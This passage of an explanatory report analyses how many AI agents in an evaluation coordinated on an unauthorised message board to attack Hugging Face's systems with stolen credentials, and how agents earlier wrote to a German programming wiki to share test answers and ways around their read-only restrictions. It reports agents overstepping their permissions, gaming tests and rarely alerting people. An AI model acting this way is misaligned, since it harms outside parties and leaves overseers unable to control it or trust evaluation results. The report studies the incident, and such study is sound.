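In the same analysis, the main reason was classified as understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications closely. Still, the difference between 97 and 21 suggests that most agents joined because they expected the attack to produce something useful for their own tasks, which a shared means explains better than a merged objective does.

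Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A third kept using stolen credentials but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. When one agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied.

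A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting people to what was happening, but none did. Some agents treated the board as the authority they should report problems to.

### Conflicts and decline

The agents' rules didn't always work. Agents ignored requests to hold off and sometimes overwrote one another's files. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. In a more successful case, an agent planned to replace another agent's missing file. It looked up how long an earlier agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and replaced the file only after the countdown ended without a veto. The file's owner later returned and thanked it.

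Agents with the same objective can get in one another's way if they don't know what the others are doing, so conflict of this kind does not prove that the agents had different objectives. Their responses to new information are better evidence of their objectives. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's data, and the share then rose rapidly to over 90%. Agents left other projects because this one looked more promising.

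PHASEONE[big] sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the software the group had to break into. They found none, and PHASEONE[big] then seemed to lose interest in the attack. This is the expected response when a means stops being useful. The agents carried out the attack for the sake of their scores, and the group had not adopted it as a new final goal.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same time. The investigators don't know why but suspect an outside process ended the runs. Activity had already fallen substantially when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The messages stayed on the board, and a later set of agents found them and began signing too. Conventions could therefore outlast the agents that made them, because other agents read the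 text they left behind.

### The earlier wiki incident

*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares the July attack with an earlier unauthorised gathering of agents, which began in May on DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki that people had almost stopped using. Agents working on timed web-research tasks had permission only to read the internet, but they found a way to write to the wiki and used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

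Simon gives a total of about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names, based on a reconstruction by independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective. Their published dataset is smaller, with 14,666 edits under 3,103 names between 11 May and 2 July, according to TechSpot. Fortune (2026) reports that roughly half the account names referred to OpenAI. The agents chose the names themselves, so the number of names is not a reliable count of agents.

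The agents also reached sites other than the wiki. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) describes how volunteers kept finding new ones, and *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports at least 12. These discoveries make it less likely that the July behaviour was a single accident, but they don't show that the cases are independent, because the agents appear to come from the same developer.

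Agents can share test answers without using them up, and posting one takes an agent only a little time. When a moderator began to delete pages, agents created backups. A group whose objective was to keep the answers available would do this, but so would separate agents that each needed the answers. Simon found no documented cases on the wiki of agents risking their own tasks, and no documented roles. The wiki is therefore evidence of shared means and coordination, but gives little reason to infer a common objective.

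### Did the population act as one?

Simon, who works at Microsoft Security, previously studied how people communicate during disasters. People who lose their usual channels often gather on whatever channels remain, develop rules there, and make some sacrifices to help strangers. Simon finds similar patterns among the agents but argues that the population is better described as a range of responses than as a single actor. Some agents directed the work, others joined it, and a few declined or challenged their peers.

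Simon is probably right that no single agent or plan controlled the group. But a group can have an objective in effect even if its members aren't unanimous, just as a country's vote can respond predictably to a tax that some citizens ignore. Simon also acknowledges that refusals were rare and seldom changed what happened, so a few refusals among several hundred agents don't rule out an objective in effect.

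The best candidate for a shared objective is getting as many ExploitGym tasks passed as possible, by whatever method works. Agents with this objective would share methods freely, move to the most promising project, and sacrifice runs that were likely to fail. Alternatively, each agent may have mainly wanted to pass its own task and been somewhat inclined to help others. This would lead to much the same behaviour, and would also explain the agent that withdrew its experiment and the one that tried to delay.

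An experiment could separate the two explanations. It would give some agents tasks they could easily pass, along with access to the board. If the group maximised total passes, these agents would still risk their runs whenever the expected gain to others was greater than their own loss. If each mainly wanted to pass its own task, most would submit their work and leave. Wijk and colleagues could not run such a test because they had no access to the main model. According to Simon, that model is now deactivated and encrypted.

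A common task may explain why the agents worked together so closely, but it isn't always enough. Simon describes a benchmark, Silo-Bench, on which agents can succeed only by combining what each one knows. The agents communicated actively but often failed to reach a correct joint answer, and groups of fifty or more never solved the hardest tasks. But Wijk and colleagues believe that the July agents achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have achieved alone. In ExploitGym, most of the agents could benefit from a discovery by any one of them, and using another agent's discovery may be easier than assembling a single answer from many parts.

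Neither incident shows a merged objective. A model's weights don't normally change during an evaluation, and nobody moved agents from the July group to a new setting to see whether they still served the group. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, warns that such channels can help agents form an ad hoc collective and make it easier for them to develop misaligned goals of their own. The July record supports the first part much better than the second, because the agents formed a collective but their shared goal was closely tied to the scores they were already pursuing.

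Training could be more dangerous in this respect, because if an agent earns reward with help from its peers, training could strengthen whatever led it to cooperate, and later copies would start with that tendency. OpenAI has said that, from May onwards, agents used unauthorised message boards during training. According to Simon, OpenAI's explanation is that the habit of opening such channels generalised from training in which agents worked together. Training could therefore turn coordination into a lasting change in the agents, but the investigators did not study this possibility, and a tendency to cooperate is not the same as a common objective.

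The evidence also has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company could redact non-public information, but they say it withheld nothing important to their conclusions apart from the omissions they note. They found most of their roughly 1,300 transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, so the transcripts can't show how the tens of thousands of other agents behaved. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, but it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They warn that its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

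GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. An internal OpenAI model accounted for about 95%. Nearly all the agents were therefore copies of one model, in one evaluation, with the same mistaken belief about how OpenAI would score them. Disagreement among copies of one model is better evidence about separately built programs than agreement is. Some of these agents did disagree, refusing to join, putting their own tasks first or ignoring the group's rules.
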